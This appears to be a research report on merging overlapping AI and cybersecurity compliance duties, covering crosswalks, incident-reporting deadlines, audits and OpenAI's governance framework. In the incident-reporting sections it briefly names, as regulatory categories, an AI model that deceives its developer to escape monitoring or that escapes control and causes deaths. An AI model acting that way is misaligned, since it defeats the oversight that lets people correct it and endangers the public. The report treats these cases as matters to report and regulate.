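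Differences in legal status cause the least trouble when merging controls. If the Act and the ISO standard call for the same test, the company can run it once and file the results for both. However, this overlap does not make an ISO certificate evidence of compliance with the Act.

A bigger obstacle is that the frameworks regulate different things. Dhiman points out that a control that satisfies the standard for the whole organisation doesn't automatically satisfy Article 10 for a particular system. Meeting Article 10 may not satisfy the standard either, which counts against the judgement in *UGAF-ITS* that Article 10 includes the ISO data controls. A company could meet Article 10 for its credit-scoring tool while neglecting the data behind its other products. Article 10 is more detailed but applies to fewer systems, so "intersects with" may describe the relationship better than "superset".

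The frameworks treat risk differently, which affects when their requirements apply. The AI Act classifies a system by risk in advance, whereas the NIST framework has an organisation measure risk in context, and the ISO standard has the organisation assess risk and keep reducing it.

In Dhiman's example of the system that sorts medical scans, the company records that the system is legally high-risk, then does one risk assessment for the Act, the NIST framework and the ISO impact assessment. One set of clinical validation, robustness and security tests also serves all three. Even if these tests show that little risk remains, the company still has to meet every legal duty for high-risk systems.

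This is why Dhiman advises against averaging the legal and measured verdicts. If a company scored "high" as 3 and "low" as 1, the average would be 2, or "medium". If it then applied its medium-risk controls, it could omit something the law requires. Neither assessment supports "medium". The legal verdict determines which duties apply, while the measured one helps the company decide where more safety work would be useful.

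Dhiman builds these distinctions into a taxonomy for a shared register of controls. Its five layers separate a framework's purpose, what it regulates, its logic of risk, its controls and the evidence of compliance. Dhiman groups the controls into eight subject areas, such as data governance and human oversight. Each control links to the requirements it came from and to the evidence that the company has met them. A changed deadline should then affect only part of the register.

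Dhiman derived the taxonomy from documents and illustrated it with two worked examples, but acknowledges that no field study or controlled experiment has validated it. It is still unknown whether the taxonomy saves work or prevents mistakes. Readers can check the three differences against the legal texts and standards without a field trial. The paper also assumes a company with large cloud systems and central security and compliance teams.

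### How far mappers agree

If two competent people map the same documents differently, the merged list depends on which of them the company hired. Researchers often measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

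*AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) reports the largest of the human comparisons here. Two security researchers independently compared 1,007 NIST security controls with the written policies of two organisations, and judged whether the policies covered each control fully, partly or not at all. Their agreement was substantial, with a kappa of 0.76 for one organisation and 0.71 for the other. Most disputes were between full and partial coverage, typically because a policy met the main objective but omitted details such as who was responsible or how often reviews should happen. A company needs to make this same distinction correctly before it treats one requirement as meeting another.

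A high rate of agreement between experts can be mostly due to chance. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts reviewed 37 requirements that a tool had derived from the AI Act and judged whether each one supported the broader principles linked to it. The principles came from the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI. Pairs of experts gave the same answer 90% of the time, but "yes" was so common that chance alone would have produced 88%. Corrected for chance, agreement was about 0.17 based on these rounded figures, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' objections were also substantive. One was that a technical dossier doesn't by itself provide human oversight of a system.

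Reviewers may also agree because they follow the same guide. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), two annotators matched security rules, written as instructions for an AI coding agent, to the agent's built-in controls. They agreed on 96.5% of 115 items. They agreed less often, on 90% of 180 items, about whether a passage was a security rule at all. Both used the same written guide, and the study concludes only that people can reproduce its labels with that guide, since the guide itself might set the boundaries between labels in the wrong place.

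Moving that line can change the number of matches even when the experts' judgements stay the same. Schroeder (2026), in *Argument-Aware Semantic Alignment of Normative Texts*, used 324 expert-labelled pairs of requirements from a security standard for power grids and a NIST cybersecurity framework. The experts had scored the strength of each relationship, from 2 for partial support to 8 for an exact or near match. Schroeder excluded pairs that scored 2, to get a mapping good enough for an audit, and 198 matches remained after this and other cleaning. Someone looking only for background reading could reasonably have kept the weaker pairs.

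Language models can do some of this work, though the studies' methods differ too much to compare their results directly. Saha and Shukla's automated system reached F1 scores of 88.5% and 82.3% against the researchers' agreed answers. F1 measures accuracy and penalises both false matches and missed ones. *ReCon* (2026) tested how well eight small models could judge conformity with 93 international security controls, and their kappa values ranged from 0.04 to 0.53. These models are much weaker than the best ones, so their low scores are weak evidence of what a frontier developer could achieve with its own models.

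Simple word matching performs badly, reaching an F1 of only about 0.30 against the mappings in *AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026). *AspisAI* also checked seven mappings against NIST's published references. Four matched exactly, and three pointed to a different control in the same family. Seven is too few for a reliable match rate, but a different control in the same family can still be the wrong one.

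Some crosswalks have not been tested for agreement between people. A single curator reviewed the mappings in *AppSec Core* (2026), a model of secure software development. A check of 138 pairs against published references found agreement well above chance, but an independent expert review has not yet been done. Butt and colleagues also did their own coding. They plan to have two practitioners independently code 30 obligations, aiming for a kappa of at least 0.70, and say the crosswalk will need revision if the results are unstable.

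None of these studies had independent experts match SB 53 to the EU Code, so they don't measure how well people would agree on the rules that matter most to a frontier developer. But Saha and Shukla's way of settling disputes would work for those rules too. They counted a control as fully covered only when the policy clearly addressed its main elements, and otherwise called the coverage partial. A developer could likewise merge two requirements only when the match is clearly complete, and keep any unmatched demand as a separate item. This may duplicate some work, but mistaking a partial match for a complete one could leave a legal duty unmet.

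## What large consolidation projects achieved

Banks faced overlapping rulebooks years before AI developers did. *International frameworks for cyber resilience in the financial sector* (2019), a set of slides from the Center for Latin American Monetary Studies (CEMLA), reports that the financial sector had 156 regulatory or supervisory initiatives on cybersecurity and 173 related documents by 2019. Regulators often asked for the same thing in different words. In response, an industry coalition merged the requirements into a single list, the Financial Services Cybersecurity Profile, which US regulators have been willing to work with. Teams working on AI have since tried similar mergers, with much less outside scrutiny.

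### The financial sector's Profile

About 150 financial institutions and 300 experts developed the Profile, with feedback from regulators. They took the structure of NIST's cybersecurity framework and added sections on governance and on dependence on suppliers. Under each heading they wrote *diagnostic statements*, which a firm confirms or denies, and listed the rules behind each one. Where several agencies had similar requirements, the drafters chose the simplest or most common wording. This keeps the list readable, but the chosen wording isn't necessarily the strictest, so a firm may still need to look up the original rule.

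For example, one statement is that a firm's business units continually assess the cyber risks of their own activities. It cites fifteen passages in supervisory documents. The firm picks one of eight answers, including "partial", "not tested" and "I don't know".

The first version condensed more than 2,300 regulatory provisions into 277 statements and nine tiering questions, a reduction its makers put at about 88%. The nine questions sort firms by how much their failure would damage the economy. A firm that regularly handles at least 5% of the value of transactions in a critical market, such as foreign exchange, goes straight into Tier 1. Tier 2 is for firms with mission-critical services or more than five million customer accounts, Tier 3 for well-connected firms with one to five million accounts, and Tier 4 for small firms such as community banks. Firms in Tiers 1 to 4 answer 277, 262, 188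 and 136 statements respectively. A community bank gets no advice on which of its 136 statements to address first.

According to slides by the Profile's makers, the council that coordinates US bank supervisors named the Profile as one of four standardised ways to assess cybersecurity, and the Federal Reserve said it would welcome information in the Profile's format. ABA Banking Journal (2021) also reported that regulators accept the Profile, but the journal's publisher, the American Bankers Association, helped to develop the Profile.

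The adoption figures also come from insiders. The Cyber Risk Institute maintains the Profile, and DTCC, a financial infrastructure company with a seat on the institute's board, said about 100 firms on four continents used it. Josh Magri, the institute's founder, later spoke of thousands of users in an interview with FS-ISAC, an information-sharing group for the financial sector.

Better evidence of acceptance came in August 2026, when the US Treasury based a new document on the Profile. The Treasury's *Financial Services* (2026) uses statements from Tier 4 to set voluntary cybersecurity goals for companies that supply banks. A supplier that handles no sensitive data and performs no critical function gets 113 controls, and one that does either gets 167. The baseline for a regulated financial institution is 208, although the figures in that row of the table add up to 198. The Treasury says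 that using the document does not guarantee compliance with any law.

Version 2.2 of the Profile, released in 2026, condenses more than 3,500 regulatory expectations into 318 statements, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult. That is 41 more statements than the original, but by the makers' method of calculation the reduction rose from 88% to about 91% because the Profile now refers to more rules. The starting figure of 2,300 provisions is also uncertain, since Magri told FS-ISAC that the original 277 statements replaced around 3,000 questions.

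The institute has also helped to produce an AI counterpart. The Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework on 19 February 2026, and more than 100 financial institutions contributed to it, according to the law firm Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. It has 230 control objectives. *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, by the law firm Cooley, explains that a bank uses a questionnaire to establish how far it has gone in adopting AI, then finds the controls for its stage. The framework's sources include the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the Profile, and KPMG describes its aim as "contextualizing, not replacing" existing standards.

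This newer list is longer than the NIST AI framework it builds on, which has 72 subcategories. The sector's coordinating council calls the list "an operationalization" of that framework, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, and specific instructions take up more entries than general ones. A frontier developer would probably encounter the new framework as a supplier, because its controls cover third-party risk and a bank could pass those requirements on.

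### Merged lists for AI

*The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025), from the AI governance software company Credo AI, builds its merged list of controls from risks. The team compiled 50 scenarios in which AI could cause harm, drawing mainly on three existing catalogues. They wrote at least one control for each scenario, producing more than 100 drafts, then merged overlapping drafts until 41 remained. The reduction shows how much the team's own drafts repeated each other, so it isn't evidence of how much the laws overlap.

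The team then tested the list against Colorado's first AI law, since repealed. Existing controls matched 13 of its 14 requirements. None matched the duty to disclose algorithmic discrimination after discovering it, so the team added a 42nd control, a general mechanism for responding to incidents. This is a decent result for a list built from risks rather than from the statute, and it suggests that a fairly small set of measures recurs across AI rules. But the test covered only one law, the team did the matching itself, and the paper is inconsistent about the number of requirements, which its methods section gives as twelve.

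The 42 controls vary widely in scope. One sets up access controls for AI systems. Another reads, in full, "Establish frontier AI safety framework", and would contain the example developer's entire safety policy. Much of the detail has moved into what the researchers call a control's *configuration*, the list of tasks that a particular law or risk calls for. For instance, New York City's law on automated hiring tools falls under a general control on fairness testing but also requires a specific calculation of disparate impact. Two companies could therefore report the same control as complete after doing quite different work.

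The controls have little acceptance outside the AI governance company that supplied the reviewers, six people at first and later seven. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently assessed whether following the controls produces compliance. They also name the "lack of risk quantification" as a critical limitation, so the controls are not ranked by importance.

The nearest thing to an ordering of controls is a count of how many risk scenarios each control addresses. Adversarial testing addresses the most, with eight, and the paper suggests that controls with high counts are foundational. That may be true of adversarial testing, but the count depends on how the catalogue divides its risks. It splits harmful content into three scenarios that share the same controls, so each of those controls is counted three times when it could have been counted once.

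The transport framework *UGAF-ITS* reduced 154 obligations to 12 controls. Butt and colleagues wrote software that applies these controls to four invented deployments, ranging from a city junction with twelve AI components to a rural one with two. In the deployments that span vehicles, roadside equipment and the cloud, the controls covered an average of 91.7% of the obligations in each framework.

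That figure excludes about eight duties under the AI Act, such as those on conformity assessment and CE marking, and ten NIST items on organisational context and stakeholder engagement. The researchers had set these aside because engineers can't turn them into technical controls. Including them would bring coverage to roughly 76% for both the Act and the NIST framework. The exclusions are reasonable for an engineering checklist, but a company that mistook the checklist for its full set of duties would overlook obligations it still has, such as CE marking.

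The researchers also estimated that a company following the three frameworks separately would need 37 documents, while the merged version needs 20, a reduction of 45.9%. The reduction is only 25% for the rural junction and 50% for a bus corridor. They note that the result depends on the starting list. With 33 separate documents the reduction would be 39.4%, and with 41 it would be 51.2%. The merged version may not have fewer pages, because one of its 20 documents is a technical file that follows the AI Act's detailed template and adds sections for the other two frameworks.

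No transport operator supplied data or reviewed the scenarios. The software selects controls by where the AI runs, so a deployment with no cloud component doesn't get the control on assessing suppliers. The software doesn't rank the controls, which are numbered 1 to 12 in the order the team wrote them. The researchers say stakeholders would have to validate any weights assigned to the duties.

The largest AI collection groups similar measures but doesn't merge duplicates. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents. The researchers, most of them at MIT, sorted 815 of these (98%) into four categories and 23 subcategories. The 16 that didn't fit included items such as "avoiding hype". The counts from the 13 documents add up to exactly 831, so a measure that appears in three documents has three entries. The taxonomy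 makes similar measures easier to find, but someone still has to decide which entries are the same.

Similar labels can make consolidation harder. All 13 documents discuss "risk management", for example, but they define it differently or not at all. The team tried using the language models of the time to extract mitigations, but the models sometimes invented, combined or omitted them, so people did the extraction.

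Saeri and colleagues warn that how often a type of mitigation appears in the taxonomy does not necessarily reflect its importance. Testing and auditing has 127 entries and model alignment has nine, but NIST's document on generative AI and a British government guide together supply 45% of all the entries, while California's SB 1047 supplies ten. The researchers did not assess how effective the mitigations are, what they cost or how they interact.

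### Aligning the rules themselves

None of these projects changed the underlying rules. The United States has been trying to make a new federal rule on cyber incident reports fit with the existing ones, which is harder. A single incident at a utility can trigger reports to several federal agencies, "each with its own clock and definition", according to *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber.

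Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. The rule that implements it will require critical infrastructure operators to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for finishing it. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), many commenters asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden and closer alignment with other federal reporting rules. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November.

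Some of the delay had nothing to do with merging rules. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) mentions a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. But overlapping rules are an obstacle too. Geller (2026) reported in *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* that in September, representatives of three infrastructure sectors told the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, that conflicting and redundant cyber rules made their jobs much harder.

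Different definitions of an incident are a harder problem than different deadlines, because a company can work to the earliest deadline. If an event counts as an incident for one agency but not for another, the company has to make two decisions about it, and one form with one deadline won't remove the second. CISA also can't rewrite other agencies' definitions by itself. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), but companies can't check that until the government publishes the text.

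Magri doubts that full harmonisation is possible even within finance and advises regulators to aim for a common approach instead of identical provisions. The Profile was easier to complete because it did not require any regulator to give up a rule.

### Less work, less risk?

The headline reductions can't be compared with one another, since each project counted different things.

| Project | Started from | Ended with | What decides which items apply |
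|---|---|---|---|
| Financial sector Profile, first version | Over 2,300 regulatory provisions | 277 statements, 9 tiering questions | Damage to the economy if the firm fails |
| Unified Control Framework | Over 100 draft controls | 42 controls | The risks and laws relevant to a particular use of AI |
| *UGAF-ITS* | 154 obligations | 12 controls | Where the AI runs |
| MIT taxonomy | 831 mitigations | The same 831 in 23 groups, with 16 left over | The reader's choice |

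The Profile may save work. Before it existed, cybersecurity teams at financial firms spent 40% of their time on compliance, according to a survey that Magri cites. DTCC says the figure for security chiefs was up to 40%. Neither source gives a comparable figure for firms that adopted the Profile, so the size of any saving is unknown.

In one example from the CEMLA slides, four US regulators asked about checks on suppliers in five different ways. With the Profile, a bank can answer once, which could save time. But the regulators wanted different documents, including a list of approved software suppliers, a policy and an overview of the monitoring process, and the bank may still have to produce each one for an examiner.

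Evidence that consolidation reduced risk is weaker still. The Profile's makers plausibly argue that staff who spend less time on paperwork can spend more on defence, but they don't compare breaches before and after. The AI projects didn't measure harm at all. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), which proposes a way to verify who exercises each control, points out that a company can map a control to the right regulation while nobody enforces it. Its author is promoting a complementary product of sorts, but the objection is sound, and Eisenberg and colleagues themselves call independent evaluation critical.

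The levels in the Treasury's goals come closest to a ranking. The document describes them as stepping stones, and a supplier could sensibly put the 113 baseline controls in place before the rest of the 167. That gives a sequence of two large blocks, with no order inside either. The Profile's tiers do not show how important each control is. A statement may apply only to the largest banks because their failure would hurt everyone else, and the control behind it could be just as valuable to a small bank as the ones on its own list.

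## Taking the strictest rule, and where there is none

The financial sector's Profile merged similar rules by keeping the simplest or most common wording. The alternative is to keep the most demanding wording, since a company that encrypts its model weights to the highest standard required has also met every lower one. This works when requirements differ only in how much they demand, but the rules for frontier AI often differ in other ways.

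### Sets of acceptable practices

A requirement divides a company's possible practices into those that comply and those that don't. *Legal Requirements Analysis* (2023), a chapter on turning law into software specifications, defines compliance as facts matching a norm, which describes how things should be, and breach as any discrepancy between the two. A company with several requirements to meet therefore has to choose practices that comply with all of them.

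Sometimes meeting one requirement also meets all the others, which makes it the *strictest rule*. For example, any report filed within a 72-hour deadline also meets a 15-day deadline. If two laws call for partly different tests, neither is stricter, and the company has to meet both. If no action can satisfy both requirements, they conflict.

*Requirements Engineering Aspects of a Geographically Distributed Architecture* (Spichkova and Schmidt, 2015) turns this idea into a procedure for companies that build software for several countries. The company starts with an empty list and goes through the legal requirements one at a time.

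- If the list already contains the same requirement or a stronger version, the company skips the new one.
- If the new requirement is stronger than some on the list, it replaces them.
- If it is neither weaker nor stronger than anything on the list, the company adds it.

The company gets the same final list whatever order it works in, as long as it judges consistently which requirement is stronger. Spichkova and Schmidt did not try the procedure on real laws.

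Gordon and Breaux (2013), in *A cross-domain empirical study and legal evaluation*, tried a similar method they call requirements water marking, which reconciles the rules of several jurisdictions into a single high or low standard of care. It reduced the number of requirements by 76% across eight jurisdictions for laws on notifying people of data breaches, but by only 15% across four for laws on keeping medical records. The reduction evidently depends a great deal on the subject. The method also exposed trade-offs and possible conflicts that a company would have to resolve for itself.

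### One incident, several reports

Incident reporting looks like an ideal case for the strictest rule because every framework sets a deadline. Lawyers at Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork, but on this subject the states have a lot in common. The statutes, as printed in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. It can be

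- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury,
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised,
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The deadlines and recipients differ.

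| Framework | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 72 hours | learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
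| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | becomes aware that its model was involved | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

For any one event, a company can compare these deadlines and work to the earliest, because filing early never breaks the others. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and someone dies, but the danger has passed. California allows 15 days, the Code allows ten, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so a company that files everywhere within 72 hours is on time. If the model also caused a serious and irreversible disruption to a power grid, the Code's two-day deadline comes first, so no framework has the shortest deadline for every event.

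The deadlines are a little harder to compare because the reporting periods start at different points. New York's 72 hours start when a company has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators won both the 72 hours and that trigger in bargaining with Governor Kathy Hochul, who had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. A shorter period can end later if it starts later. If a company has good reason on Monday to believe that an incident has occurred but confirms its model's role only on Friday, New York's 72 hours end on Thursday, while the Code's two days might end on Sunday. It would be unwise to rely on the later date, however, because the Code also covers causes that a company merely suspects. The safe course is to count every period from the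 first reasonable suspicion.

The frameworks also disagree about which events a company has to report at all.

| Event | Three state laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes control and someone dies | 72 hours (New York, Illinois) or 15 days (California) | 10 days |
| A thief copies model weights and nobody is hurt | No report | 5 days |
| A model irreversibly disrupts a power grid, with no injuries and damage below $1 billion | No report | 2 days |
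| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and materially increases catastrophic risk, but does no harm yet | 72 hours or 15 days | Probably no deadline |

The European definition of an incident is much broader than California's, as Fine notes in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, but it does not necessarily include everything that California's does. The Code's four deadlines all depend on harm or a security breach, and a model that deceives its developer may have caused neither. A company that reported only what the Code requires could therefore fail to make a report it owes to California.

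The reports also differ in content. The states require the date, a short plain statement, and the reasons why the event counts as a critical safety incident under their law. The Code's first report has seven items, including the victims, the chain of events, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. If the company doesn't yet know something, it can say so. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final version with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. The Commission also released its own form in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

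No single report is strict enough to satisfy every authority. Even New York and Illinois, which have almost the same rule, need separate reports because each report must go to a different office. A company can still follow one strict procedure. It starts the clock at the first reasonable suspicion, checks the event against each definition, gathers all the facts that any authority asks for, and sends each authority its own report by the earliest deadline. This procedure combines the most demanding parts of several frameworks, and no single framework requires all of it.

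Legislators could reduce the duplication in a way the three state laws already contain. Each law allows the state to designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own, and a developer may then follow the federal rule instead. New York also requires copies of the federal reports. Illinois accepts a federal rule only if that rule also requires comparable independent audits. None of these clauses covers the EU Code or another state's law, so a report made to New York within 72 hours does not count in California.

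In Europe, the Commission has proposed a single portal for reports of cyber incidents, which the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises as "report once, share many". The industry association DIGITALEUROPE wants the portal to cover the AI Act as well (*Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now*, 2026). A portal would spare companies from filing with several recipients, but other differences between reporting rules would remain. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that, under the main EU cybersecurity directive, the existing rules on what triggers a report, what it must contain and when it is due would not change.

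### An audit and an evaluation

Illinois and the EU Code require different kinds of outside scrutiny of a developer, though a crosswalk could easily link the two duties.

The yearly audit in Illinois checks compliance with the law's rules on safety policies and model reports. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses the company's internal controls, and describes any material departures from the rules. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

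Under the Code, outside evaluators test the model itself, for example to find out whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. They need expertise in the risk and in testing models, and they may need access to the model's internal workings or to a version with few safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. METR reads the Code as calling for outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless an exception applies, and at least every six months afterwards for a company's most capable models.

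Neither the duty to be audited under Illinois law nor the duty to have outsiders test the model is stricter than the other, and a company has to do both. A company could pass the Illinois audit without any outsider having tested its model, because the law requires it only to describe how it uses third parties. Outside evaluators could also find a model safe while the company broke Illinois law by failing to publish a changed safety policy within 30 days.

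The two jobs can still share some work. If the company promises in its published policy to run the evaluations that the Code requires, the Illinois auditor will have to check whether it ran them, because the law requires the company to follow its policy. The same documents and security arrangements might serve both visits.

It is less clear whether one firm could do both jobs. It would need both sets of skills, and as auditor it would be checking the company's account of an evaluation the firm itself had done. The Illinois law allows a company to pay its auditor but doesn't specify whether other paid work for the same company creates a forbidden financial interest, so a cautious company would hire two firms.

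### Contradictions and costs

Two duties contradict each other only if no possible action satisfies both. Many apparent conflicts turn out to be expensive or awkward combinations.

Record keeping is a familiar example. The Code requires signatories to keep incident documentation for at least five years, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. An incident record may well include a user's conversations. Neither rule is clearly stricter, because a strict rule on records means keeping them longer and a strict rule on privacy means deleting them sooner. But the Code's retention duty applies "without prejudice to Union law", so the GDPR takes precedence wherever it requires deletion. A company can often satisfy both by removing names and other identifying details and keeping the sequence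 of events, though this takes work and may destroy evidence that the same person was behind several incidents.

Two of the Code's own requirements can also conflict over logging. A signatory has to watch for incidents, which gives it a reason to record what people do with its model. But it may not undermine an outside evaluation by storing or analysing the evaluators' test runs without their express permission. A company that logs everything by default could break this rule without noticing. To avoid this, it can ask for permission in the contract or give evaluators a separate connection that it doesn't log.

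Outside access creates a similar tension with security, since every auditor who handles confidential material could leak it. The Illinois law deals with this by letting the developer require auditors to read documents on its premises and make no copies. This makes the audit slower and more expensive, but the developer can comply with both duties.

Disclosure and secrecy rules are harder to reconcile between the US and the EU. The three state laws let a company redact its published documents to comply with "any federal or state law", but they don't mention foreign law. The Code allows redactions in incident reports only where other EU law requires them, and it doesn't mention American law.

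Suppose that criminals use a model to break into an American military network, that the attack also causes a serious cybersecurity breach in Europe, and that the US government classifies the details. The Code requires the company to tell the AI Office what it knows about the chain of events, but American law forbids it to pass on classified information. If both authorities insisted, no report would satisfy them, and only a rule about which law takes precedence could settle the matter. Leaving the European market would avoid such conflicts in future but wouldn't remove the duty to report an incident that has already happened. The lack of an exception for incident reports looks like an oversight, because the Code allows redactions in model reports when national security laws that bind the company require them.

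The opposite case is less serious. If EU law barred a company from publishing some detail about its model, the state laws would not expressly let the company redact it. But those laws mostly require descriptions and summaries, which the company writes itself, so it could usually leave the detail out.

Outright contradictions therefore seem to be rare. *SCITUS* (2026), which adapts the NIST framework to Canada, compared the country's federal and provincial AI requirements. It found 23 requirements that several jurisdictions share and described conflicting ones as "minimal". But these rules all belong to one country's legal system, and the military network example suggests that conflicts are more likely between countries with separate secrecy laws.

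Where the sets of acceptable practices overlap, a company can comply with all the frameworks, including the RAISE Act and the Code, without deciding which matters more. The New York and Illinois laws are consistent with this approach, since each provides that its duties apply in addition to those under other laws.

The overlap also passes the five tests for arbitrary choices. It stays the same if someone renames a framework or splits a requirement in two, and it involves no scores to rescale. If another state copied SB 53 word for word, the company would have to report to one more office but wouldn't have to make any practice stricter. Adding an unrelated requirement creates a new task without changing the old ones. The second premise of the case for a merged ordering is that a company can meet all the matched requirements together. That premise therefore holds for most of these rules, with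 a few exceptions that lawyers can identify in advance.

### What joint compliance leaves open

A company that knows where the rules overlap still has to choose what to do within that overlap. *Theory of Regulatory Compliance for Requirements Engineering* (2010) points out that a goal may have many possible solutions, and that each has to be checked against the law, but several may pass. The Code's security goal must cover attacks by outsiders without state backing, which the Code defines as groups of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A company that can stop such a group complies with this part of the Code, as does one that spends far more and can also stop a foreign intelligence service. Since both meet the requirement, the reason for choosing one level of security over the other has to come from an assessment of risk, such as what a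 thief could do with the model.

A second objection is that applying the strictest rule everywhere imposes the burden of one jurisdiction's rules on all the others. *SCITUS* does this by design, including the requirements of every Canadian jurisdiction wherever a system is in use. This simplifies compliance, but it also lets the strictest legislature decide how companies must act in places whose own legislators chose milder rules.

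The strictest rule has to apply everywhere when a company can't vary a practice by place. For example, a company can't protect a set of model weights to one standard for European customers and a lower one for Californians, because a thief who copies the weights anywhere has the whole model. Reports are easy to separate, so a company can send New York its report after three days and take another week to give California a fuller one. It needs a reason to send both on the third day, such as wanting a single procedure that tired staff can follow in an emergency. An early report is more likely to contain mistakes, though all three states allow amended versions.

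The most serious objection is that complying with everything takes money and people. In terms of sets, a budget is one more requirement, met only by practices the company can afford. Suppose three controls cost €4 million each and the company has €10 million this year. It can afford any two but not all three. A crosswalk that compares requirements two at a time would show no conflict, since every pair is compatible. The company still has to postpone a control, delay the model that needs it or find more money, and the overlap of the legal requirements doesn't determine which control should wait.

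A large developer's scarcest resource is often the time of a few specialists. In the first two days after an incident, the same engineers may have to stop the harm, preserve the evidence and explain what happened to five different authorities. Hardly anyone would dispute that stopping the harm comes first. The choice is much harder in an ordinary month, when the company has to decide whether those engineers start with the security work or the model tests, and justify its decision.

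## How OpenAI and Anthropic combined several laws in one document

Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried to satisfy SB 53 and the EU Code with a single document. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Neither company merged its framework with its older, voluntary safety policy, which has its own definitions and thresholds.

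### OpenAI's shared vocabulary

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the safety policy SB 53 requires and the public summary the EU Code calls for. The full European version presumably contains more detail, so outsiders can't tell whether it puts controls in any order.

California's law concerns "catastrophic" risks and the European rules concern "systemic" ones. OpenAI's document calls both "systemic" and puts them through the same process. It covers every risk and every model that either law covers, which doesn't require deciding which law matters more.

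The list of risks has four categories:

- cyber offence,
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats,
- harmful manipulation, and
- loss of control.

The Code names the same four risks. California's law doesn't mention manipulation, but it does cover murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI put these crimes under loss of control. That keeps the list short, but the company's tiers for loss of control mostly measure how autonomous and deceptive a model is, and a model might extort money from strangers without being especially good at hiding from its developer.

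OpenAI illustrates the severity of systemic risk with a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. SB 53 uses the same figures but also counts serious injuries. OpenAI's definition uses the word "including", so milder harms can qualify. The figures are little help in judging manipulation, because a campaign that swings an election may cause no deaths or property damage.

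OpenAI's incident response plan uses its own broad definitions, chosen to suit the people who act on them. Staff first assess and investigate a possible incident, then check which laws require a report. This is close to the single strict procedure described in the previous section, and it spares engineers from learning several legal definitions.

Some duties stay separate inside the merged document. OpenAI's American company is responsible for complying with SB 53, and its Irish subsidiary is responsible for the Code. For models under the AI Act, OpenAI promises to update a model report when its safety case no longer holds and to produce a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the Code.

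OpenAI also treated the four risks unequally. Cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control each have three tiers, though the loss-of-control tiers are provisional except where they concern AI self-improvement. Harmful manipulation has no tiers, and OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory. In the CBRN category, a Tier 1 model adds little to what a search engine offers. A Tier 2 model can help someone with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human intervention once it has the right equipment.

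### The policy OpenAI kept

When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it said that its voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The framework tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. OpenAI marked nuclear and radiological threats, among other areas, for further research. The framework doesn't depend on the laws' computing thresholds, so it can cover a dangerous model that is too small for either law.

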